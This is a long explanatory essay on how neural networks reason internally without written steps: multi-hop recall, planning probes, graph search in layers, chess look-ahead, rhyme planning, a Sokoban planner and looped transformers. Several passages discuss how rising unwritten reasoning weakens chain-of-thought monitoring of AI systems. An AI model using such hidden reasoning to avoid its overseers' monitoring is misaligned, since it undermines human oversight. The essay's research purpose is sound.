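Simple questions that combine facts help to explain why models fail with so many layers to spare. One example is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each recall a hop. This question takes only two hops, the second dependent on the first, and a person who knew both facts would find it easy.

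In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on two-hop questions and found that the models often made the first hop internally. Larger models were better at the first hop, but not clearly better at using its result for the second.

Eden Biran and colleagues found a likely reason in the same year. A language model seems to retrieve a fact over a particular range of layers. The result of the first hop appeared in fairly early layers, and the second hop started later, sometimes after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. To test this, they copied activity from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the rest of the pass. For many of the questions that a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. The model had the knowledge, but the intermediate result came too late for the layers that could have used it to retrieve the second fact.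 The fisherman's "bank" has the same problem, because the network settles its meaning too late for the lower layers to use.

A network can avoid the problem by storing another copy of the second fact in higher layers, which uses up parameters, or by finishing the first hop sooner. If the network writes down "86", the problem doesn't arise.

A model can also answer such questions correctly without working through the steps. It may complete "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" with "Paris" because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often appear together, without first identifying the country as France. Good tests, such as the question about Tesla, use pairs of facts that people are unlikely to have connected in writing.

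Ryan Greenblatt, who also tested filler tokens, built such a test and found that newer models do much better. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro reached about 60% at best. Gemini's accuracy was lower on three hops, even with filler, and all the models were close to chance on four. The early failures therefore weren't caused by a fixed limit of the design, but even the best model could chain only a few facts in a network with room for far more steps.

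### How far ahead a model looks while writing

If models could silently work out much more than they write, their internal activity should reveal the answer well before the written chain of thought reaches it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this on 12 kinds of task in two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks to give it the best chance of planning ahead. For each layer, they trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer, the length of the chain and each of the next eight tokens from the activity at a single token.

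One task is to determine whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence, and the models solve it by counting through the digits. After the specially trained model had counted the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the models could have looked one digit further ahead, but there was no sign that they did.

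A probe can miss information that a network stores in an unusual form. But the same kind of probe easily found the answer one step later, so the models at least weren't storing it in that form any earlier.

The chain's length was also hard to predict from its first tokens, except in two tasks where longer inputs lead to longer chains. A probe can use that relationship even if the model has no plan. The probe for upcoming tokens had the correct token among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and usually did worse after that.

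For questions about knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues consider this a hunch, not a finished plan, because on almost every task the early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told not to think.

Even so, the probe's early confidence can show when a chain is unnecessary. In one test, Qwen3-32B skipped its chain whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. It skipped 16% of the chains on common-sense questions, 12% on MMLU and none on the counting task, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. This agrees with the benchmark comparisons, in which written steps matter little for recalling a fact and a great deal for calculation.

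### Better prediction, more unwritten reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest models can do more without writing steps down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers at OpenAI found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a model's perplexity after pretraining falls. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved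 reasoning without a chain of thought.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post that collects evidence from several sources, also concludes that a lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. The post asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models.

A plausible reason for the link is that people often leave out their working, so a model that has to predict the end of "17 × 24 = 408" has to find the product inside the network. Pretraining text contains many such gaps, and a model can lower its perplexity by learning to fill them. This would teach it to make better use of the layers it already has, which would explain how unwritten reasoning could improve quickly while the depth of open models has grown slowly.

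This is consistent with He and colleagues' theorems. Better training can bring a model closer to the best that a single pass can do and let it handle longer problems, but on a task with a low ceiling it still fails at some length. For monitoring, the range of lengths a model can handle in practice matters more than this limit. Even a developer who only wants better prediction will get a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, though it considers its measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

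## Can a network search without looping?

Models that can work out more without writing may also be able to search without it. How much search fits in one forward pass depends largely on whether the steps can merge, as the cup swaps did. The steps merge very well when the search is for a route through a network of links.

### Sixteen doors in four layers

A building has rooms numbered 0 to 16, with a one-way door from each room to the next. Room 0 has a second door, which leads to room A, then B, then C, a dead end. Someone in room 0 wants to reach room 16 and has a list of all the doors but no floor plan. Which door should they take first?

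They could trace a route with a finger, going back to the last untried door whenever they hit a dead end, until they reach the goal. Computer scientists call this depth-first search. If they try room A first, they make three moves in, three back and sixteen to the goal. Each move depends on where the finger is, so the search takes 22 steps in series.

A network can work on all the rooms at once. Each room gets a token, which holds a list of the rooms someone could get to from there. At the start, a list contains only the rooms one door away. In each layer, every token looks up the lists of all the rooms on its own list and adds them to its own. If R(v, d) is the set of rooms within d doors of room v, the layer computes

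R(v, 2d) = R(v, d) ∪ R(u₁, d) ∪ R(u₂, d) ∪ …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the rooms in R(v, d). The distance that the lists cover doubles every time:

| | Room 0's list | Room 1's list | Room 8's list | Room A's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, A | 2 | 9 | B |
| After layer 1 | 1–2, A–B | 2–3 | 9–10 | B–C |
| After layer 2 | 1–4, A–C | 2–5 | 9–12 | B–C |
| After layer 3 | 1–8, A–C | 2–9 | 9–16 | B–C |
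| After layer 4 | 1–16, A–C | 2–16 | 9–16 | B–C |

Room 1's list now includes room 16 and room A's doesn't, so one more lookup is enough to find the right door. A route of 32 doors would take five layers, and a route of 1,024 doors would take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar idea to prove that about log n layers are enough for graph connectivity.

As with the cups, reducing depth requires more width. Twenty rooms need at most 400 yes-or-no entries, but a million rooms would need a trillion. The network uses the goal only in the final lookup, so the same lists would work for any other destination.

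### Searches that resist merging

Doubling works here because the rooms are few enough to list and the person can go through any door. Suppose some doors are locked and keys lie around the building. Where someone can go then depends on which keys they are carrying, so the network needs a separate list for every combination of room and keys. With 20 rooms, ten keys give 20,480 combinations, and fifty keys give about 2 × 10¹⁶. Many puzzles have this form, including the Rubik's cube, which has too many arrangements for any network to store a list for each.

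If an opponent chooses every second door, a list of reachable rooms is of little use, because the opponent will avoid the doors that help. The search must instead determine whether some first move leaves a good second move after every possible reply, and so on to the end of the game. Deciding who can force a win in such a game is P-complete even when the input lists every position, so theorists expect it to resist merging in the same way as the growing deck of cards.

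Even on an ordinary graph, the difficulty depends on the question. In 1985 John Reif proved that it is P-complete to work out the order in which depth-first search visits the nodes if it always takes the first unexplored link. So a shallow network probably can't reproduce the route this search would take to the goal, although it can determine whether the goal is reachable.

None of this rules out a short search. A network with 15 layers can look five moves ahead at one move per layer, without any merging. The obstacle is then the number of possibilities. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 22 billion ways to play the next seven moves. A network, like a person, would have to ignore nearly all of them.

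### What small networks learn

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers learn the doubling method through training. They trained small transformers to take a list of one-way links between nodes, a start and a goal, and name the next node on a route to the goal. The same puzzle can be written as a proof. If Alice is a mammal, every mammal is warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, the first step in proving that Alice can shiver is to show that she is warm-blooded.

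How well the networks searched depended heavily on their training examples. Random graphs seldom need a search of more than one or two steps, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly on graphs that needed five. The researchers then built a training set in which every search length up to 20 was equally common and rules of thumb didn't work. A network trained on 883 million of these graphs was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tried.

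To find out how it did this, they changed one attention weight at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. In nearly all cases they could trace an unbroken series of merges, in which a node's token added the list of another node reachable from that node. The same analysis found no such series in an untrained network.

The networks did not learn perfect doubling. They often merged shorter lists than they could have, probably because training never required longer ones. Six layers could in principle cover 64 steps, but a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps covered only 13 or 14.

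As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and with eight layers almost none did at the largest sizes. Making the network bigger didn't help, and neither did letting it write out its search one move at a time, although with that method three layers were enough for every size tested.

Saparov and colleagues trained transformers that had enough layers to search, but training often failed to teach them how. The researchers concluded that future transformers would not learn to search through standard training. That goes further than the evidence, since their networks were tiny and trained only on graphs.

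### A ceiling on discovery

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested much larger models on a simpler graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The goal is at the end of one branch, and the model has to name the first node on that branch without writing anything else. Each model trained on branches of a single length, so it couldn't start with short branches and progress to longer ones.

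A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B handled five after extra training on the task. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, handled seven with a few examples in its prompt. The scoring was lenient, because a model got credit for a length if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

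Models trained on five steps could then search up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. A model that gets only the final answer as feedback learns nothing until it has the whole procedure right, which is unlikely by chance when the branches are long. This also explains why mixing easy graphs with hard ones in training let Saparov and colleagues get much longer searches from much smaller networks.

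The branches make this a weak test of search, because someone who starts at the goal and works backwards has only one link to follow at each node and never has to choose. The small transformer seems to have worked this way, since its attention concentrated on the links from the goal back to the centre. Adding layers didn't help it solve longer branches. When the researchers trained models to write down each backward step, the models solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

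### Looking ahead before each written move

A model that writes out its search can still look ahead within each pass, and the two methods combine well. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) shows how many layers each method takes.

Two layers are enough for a transformer to do plain depth-first search, writing one move per token. The first layer copies information between neighbouring tokens, so that the token at the end of each link also records where the link begins. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the search backtracks only when there are no unvisited neighbours. A single layer would have to be far wider, because for a dense graph of N nodes one token would have to receive about N² bits at once, compared with about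 N log N bits per layer when there are two.

Beyond two layers, depth goes into look-ahead. A network with k layers can check, before each move, whether a neighbour would lead to the goal within a total of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. If one does, the network moves there. Otherwise it carries on with ordinary depth-first search.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead before each move |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
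| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 129 |

In the building with 16 doors, a seven-layer network would compute at room 0 that room 1 leads to the goal. It would write 16 moves and never enter room A. Some of the seven layers do the doubling, and the rest read the links, find each node's neighbours and choose the move.

Ma and Sojoudi note that the look-ahead doesn't guarantee the shortest route. The test has a yes-or-no answer, so if two neighbours pass, the network takes the first in a fixed order. If the goal is further away than the network can look, the search may still go through a long series of dead ends. The construction also lets every token attend to the whole text, which an ordinary language model doesn't allow.

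They also proved that training can find the two-layer search, although they fixed the first layer in advance and used very symmetrical training examples. For the deeper networks they proved only that suitable weights exist.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines the network with a separate program that plays out possible continuations. The network alone, which picks a move after a single pass over the board, still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, a level very few people reach. It may do this by recognition alone, or it may also look ahead.

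Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a chess network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It suits this kind of study because it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and information about a move tends to sit at the squares the move involves. From 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's move separately, so the rook's move is the third.

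The researchers first changed each chess position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square and one layer with the activity from the changed position. If the network needed the original activity there, the replacement should make it less likely to choose the right move.

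At layer 10, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than almost any other. Replacing its activity reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% down to 13%. Replacing the activity of the most important of the 61 unrelated squares reduced them by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%. In the last layers, the important square was the one where the first move would land.

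This suggests that information travels from a future move back to the present one, and one attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it. In each puzzle, the researchers set to zero the head's attention weight from the first move's square to the third move's square. Removing this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, cut the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

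Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, a bishop or a rook can move. When the heads for the type of piece that would make the third move were blocked from reading that move's square, the network did much worse in 60% of the puzzles longer than three moves. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do from that square. A simple probe could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

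These tests are good because two of them intervene on the network instead of only detecting information in it. However, they cover only puzzles that the researchers selected to need look-ahead, and only one line of play in each. Jenner and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call search".

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network's choice of move depends on more than one line of play, using 609 positions with two about equally good moves. Interfering with the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The choice therefore seems to depend on the consequences of both lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe predicted the seventh only slightly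 better from this network than from a random one. The same attention heads appeared to handle later moves when the pattern of squares was the same, which would let the network reuse a skill.

A newer Leela network seems to assess its candidate moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity into simpler features and found the 100 that mattered most for each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features, and under 2% when the network rated one move much higher. A search that uses width in place of time would probably show this little overlap, but so would two separate groups of rules of thumb.

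### When look-ahead loses the argument

The network may find the right line and not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament between these truncated versions, the one that stopped after the twelfth layer was rated 1,117 and the whole network 2,268. About 60% of the total gain in rating came in the last three layers.

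But those layers also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first and the final output was a different move. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. The probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

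Most of the lost moves were sacrifices or other aggressive moves, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activity near the end of the network away from concern about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. A similar push raised its success rate on an ordinary set of puzzles from about 89% to 92%. Apparently, a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, had overridden a correct calculation.

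Lin and colleagues found a position where White could give checkmate in one move, but the newer network gave that move a probability of 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. Removing a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the probability of the checkmating move to 92%.

So a researcher who finds a search inside a network can't assume that the search determines the network's output. A wrong output also doesn't show that the network failed to find the right answer.

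### Choosing the rhyme first

Some of what language models write needs planning. In a line that has to rhyme, for example, the last word limits what can come before it. Anthropic gave its model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The researchers expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

Instead, they found in 2025 that features for the word "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed those features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the target word in a sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

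Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Google's Gemma 2 9B would have ended its line about a bird with "sing", but after this change it wrote of a bird "bathed in a golden light". The rhyme also influenced the earlier words of the second line. When the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, a model asked to fill the gap still chose the right rhyme more often than chance.

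Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical about how far this goes. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones often represented the rhyming sound early. But when the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the line it wrote led up to that rhyme no better than the original line did. The models mostly detected that the line was about to end and then retrieved the sound from the first line, much as Anthropic had expected Claude to do.

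Both papers find that models store the rhyme in advance, but they differ on how much it shapes the words in between. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because beating chance is easier than beating the original line. Claude may also be better at planning than small open models. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models planned better, but that a model could plan in one task and much less in another. For example, a model could choose "an" over "a" because it was going to say "accountant", yet plan very little of a couplet.

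Planning a rhyme takes few serial steps. The model has to find a word that rhymes and fits the subject, and then attention can fetch that word as the model writes the words leading up to it. The model plans several words ahead, but it doesn't have to follow a long chain of consequences.

### Giving the search a new goal

General-purpose search in johnswentworth's sense has to work for a broad class of goals, which is a much higher standard than looking ahead. The networks in this section meet that standard to very different degrees.

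Leela takes a position as input, but not a goal. The aim of winning is built into its weights, so nobody can ask it to play for a draw or to protect its queen at all costs. Its look-ahead also uses heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, so a new rule for the knight would probably disrupt it. Cruz suggests testing networks on modified chess and concedes that the present evidence isn't enough to tell whether the look-ahead is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

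Leela's training also makes it a special case. The network learned from a huge number of games to predict the moves chosen by a separate search program, which encourages look-ahead more strongly than most networks' training does. Its success shows that training can fit a useful part of a search into 15 layers, but gives less reason to expect the same from a network trained without search results.

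It is also unclear whether Leela chooses moves by scoring them against an objective, as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would. The network can also estimate the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the puzzles where it lost the right move, it gave a higher chance to the position after that move than to the position after the one it chose. But it can make that estimate only by running again on the new position. The full engine does this repeatedly, and Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough of this search outside the network, it recovers the lost moves.

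In the rhyming experiments, researchers could replace one target word with another, and the model would often write a line to fit the new one. This did give the model a new goal, but the possible goals were limited to words that might end a line.

The graph networks come closest to the definition, because the goal is one of their inputs. The same merged lists work for any destination, so changing the goal changes only the last lookup. But these networks can search only graphs of the sizes they trained on. GPT-5.4, a general model, could find its way to whichever goal the prompt named, after a few examples and with its written reasoning switched off. It managed about seven steps, though there are no wrong turns to take on that route when working back from the goal.

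## What changes when the loop is inside the network?

Leela, the chess network, starts its 15 layers afresh at every move, whereas a recurrent network can store a half-finished plan and keep working on it. The best-understood example is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets. The worker can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, which can make the level unsolvable.

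Sokoban is PSPACE-complete when its boards can be any size, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Theorists therefore don't expect its steps to merge the way cup swaps do. Even a board with 64 squares and four boxes has about 38 million positions, because the boxes can be arranged in about 635,000 ways and the worker can stand on any of the other 60 squares. The method that found the route to room 16 would need a list for each position.

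### A plan drawn on the board

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network, using only rewards, to choose moves in a game from a picture of the board. They gave it neither a planner nor the rules of the game. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move, so each move adds nine layers of computation to what it has already computed.

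After a billion steps of practice, the looped network solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and networks with the structure of a planning method built in solved 56% to 84%. So these fairly easy levels didn't require a loop, but the looped network learned much faster. After 20 million steps, it solved 80% of levels and the feedforward network solved 14%. A version of the looped network with nine different layers and no repeats learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good. It still carried its state from move to move, so the comparison tests only the repeats within a move.

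The network also did better with extra time. Showing it the first picture ten times before it had to act raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. Their network often paused before acting without being made to, and its plan changed faster during the pauses.

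In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to find a plan inside such a network that affected its moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how the weights build it. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them hold plans. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means that when a box reaches that square, the worker will push it right. The plan forms like this:

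1. High numbers appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small groups of weights copy the activity from each square to its neighbour, so paths grow a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls put negative numbers in the channels. The weights that extended a path now carry the negative numbers back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another route grow.
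4. Where two directions compete for a square, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

The third step is a form of backtracking. To test it, the researchers took a level where the network normally explores a dead end and changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones. The network then drew its path through the wall.

Some channels hold pushes up to about ten moves ahead, and others hold pushes 10 to 50 moves ahead. Two boxes can therefore cross the same square in different directions at different times without their plans interfering. Storing routes on the board takes only a few numbers per square, so the network doesn't need a list for each of 38 million positions.

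To check that the network depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set the values carried over from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute them from its current view of the board.

| Channels the researchers reset | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The network could still start a new plan at each move, so the drop shows how much it gains from keeping the old one.

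The researchers also repaired a failure by changing the weights. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On one type of level, it succeeded at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 because the activity faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the weights that carry the state from round to round by 1.2 let it solve the 40-by-40 version. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan went in circles and the rest of the activity became chaotic, so 1.2 is probably right. The original output layer fits only small boards, so a simple probe chose the moves in these tests.

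Taufeeque and colleagues present this as an example of a learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The network represents possible moves and their effects, extends several candidate paths and keeps the one with the strongest activity. It also seems to have an objective that differs slightly from its training reward, which included a small penalty for every step. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. It favored plans that connect strongly and soon, which in ordinary play are usually the shorter ones.

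This is better evidence of search than researchers have for Leela, because the explanation goes down to the weights and the same structures appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points. The explanation is incomplete, because the researchers can't say how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the worker by one square sometimes changes the plan when it shouldn't. The search is also far from general-purpose, since the target squares can be anywhere but the goal is always to put boxes on them.

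### Over the layers or along the text

The Sokoban network loops over its layers before each move and also carries its state through time. A language model can do either without the other. Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by where the loop runs:

| The loop runs | What goes round | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over the layers | Every token goes through the same layers several times | Universal Transformer, Huginn, Ouro |
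| Along the text | A layer passes its state from one token to the next | Mamba and other state-space models |
| Over both | Results from upper layers enter lower layers at a later step | Feedback transformer, Coconut |

They also count the tokens a network processes in each turn of the loop. Some networks process a whole block of text per turn, while others take several turns for one token.

Looping over the layers is the most popular choice because the network can still process all the tokens in parallel during training. But Mozer and colleagues point out that it doesn't let a network track a changing state indefinitely. If a network runs the same four layers ten times and follows one cup swap per round, it runs out of rounds before the eleventh swap, just as an ordinary stack runs out of layers. A longer text doesn't add rounds.

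A designer can let the number of rounds grow with the list, but this takes a lot of computation. With a thousand swaps and a thousand rounds, the network processes a million combinations of token and round, whereas a loop along the text would take a thousand steps. Merging steps reduces the number of rounds to about log n, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about repeated layers and filler tokens, but this works only for problems whose steps can be merged.

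### A second chance to look things up

Looping over layers does solve a different problem, which is that a model may produce an intermediate result too late to use it. A model asked which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death may produce "86" only after the layers that could have supplied "radon". In a looped network, the result of the first round enters the lowest layer in the second, so every stored fact is available again.

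*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts. Small transformers were trained on every fact and on many questions that combined two facts, but 5% of the facts appeared in none of these questions. The test questions combined only those facts. A four-layer transformer never learned to answer them when its layers ran once, but it did when they ran twice or more. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed however long it trained. It often found the intermediate result, but nothing in training had caused it to store the second fact in its deeper layers.

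The advantage also appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues trained a four-layer block that ran between 1 and 12 times and compared it with ordinary networks of the same total depth. On basic reasoning tasks, extra rounds improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as extra layers did. But according to Kohli and colleagues' summary of the results, the looped models were worse at memorising facts and predicting text, presumably because they had fewer weights for storing information.

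Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger looped model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the bottom, a block of four that repeats, and two at the top. With r rounds it applies 2 + 4r + 2 layers, so 32 rounds make 132. During training the number of rounds varied at random, which let the researchers change it afterwards:

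| Rounds | Layers applied | Simple science facts (SciQ) | Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80.0% | 28.0% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1% | 35.2% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

Nearly all the benefit came in the first 16 rounds of the loop. On arithmetic word problems, the model scored about 35% with 32 rounds and 0% with one round. It was also writing out its steps, so the loop added to the chain of thought rather than replacing it.

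An ordinary model with the same number of parameters did much worse, but it also did much less computation. OLMo 2 32B is a fairer comparison because it is an ordinary model that takes about as much computing power to train. When it had trained on as many tokens as Huginn, both models solved 28% of the arithmetic problems. Huginn solved 13% of the competition mathematics problems, against 6% for OLMo, but scored 31% on the exams, against 59%. Differences in the training text may explain some of this, but the results fit the pattern in Saunshi and colleagues' models, in which loops help with reasoning more than with knowledge.

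Ouro, from Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, is a more recent family of this kind. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on a wide range of benchmarks. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes this to better use of knowledge rather than a larger store of it. The larger model runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layers. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion, so Ouro seems to save memory more than computation.

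Ouro also learns when to stop. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), it trains first on the loss

p(1)L(1) + p(2)L(2) + … − βH(p).

L(t) measures how badly the model predicts the next token after round t, and p(t) is the probability that a small gate stops the loop there. The last term rewards the gate for spreading its probability over several rounds, which keeps it from favoring one round too early. In a second stage, the language model stays fixed and only the gate trains, learning to predict whether another round is worth running.

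Some methods improve the reasoning of an ordinary trained model by repeating layers, without further training. Mozer and colleagues suggest that this works because each layer adds to the existing lists of numbers instead of replacing them, so neighbouring layers already represent things in similar ways.

### What made the small puzzle solvers work

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They described it as inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters, it reportedly solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those De Varda and colleagues gave to people and models.

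*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on the benchmark's hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in place of the two modules, scored within about 5 points of the original, so the brain-inspired structure contributed little.

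A simpler loop around the whole model mattered much more. HRM produces a draft answer, then decides whether to stop or run again from where it left off. Allowing one round of revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled it. But much of this benefit remained when the trained model ran only once. In that setting, a model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round. At least part of the loop's benefit therefore came from better training rather than extra computation when answering.

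HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code and, unlike a person, has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can answer. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the puzzles in the test, it still scored 31%, so little of what it learned from other puzzles transferred.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified the design and won ARC Prize's first paper award for 2025. One network of about 7 million parameters keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, then uses it to revise the answer, and repeats. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, removed even this schedule. Their network has two layers and picks one of them at random at every step:

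| Puzzle | HRM | TRM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 47.4% |

Running the random network for more steps than in training raised its Sudoku score to 89.2% and its maze score to 87.1%. It's hard to see how any particular arrangement of modules could be essential if a random order works as well. On Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1, though, correcting the network's intermediate answers during training was important. Without this, the random network memorised its Sudoku puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

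These networks see the whole puzzle at once and revise the whole answer, whereas a language model must commit to one token at a time. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) adapted TRM to predict the next token and gave every design the same computation budget. On adding, copying and reversing short strings, the adapted TRM got only 10% to 12% of characters right. An ordinary transformer got 80% on addition and 100% on the other two. The test was small, and the adaptation had to remove TRM's view of the whole sequence and its memory between passes, which may be what made TRM work.

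### Feeding back vectors in place of words

In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the list of numbers from the top of the network back in as the next input instead of writing its intermediate steps as tokens. It repeats this for a set number of steps and then writes its answer. This is the form of latent reasoning closest to an ordinary chain of thought, because each step is still a full pass through the network and later steps can still look back at earlier ones. But the loop can carry thousands of numbers, while a written token carries about 18 bits.

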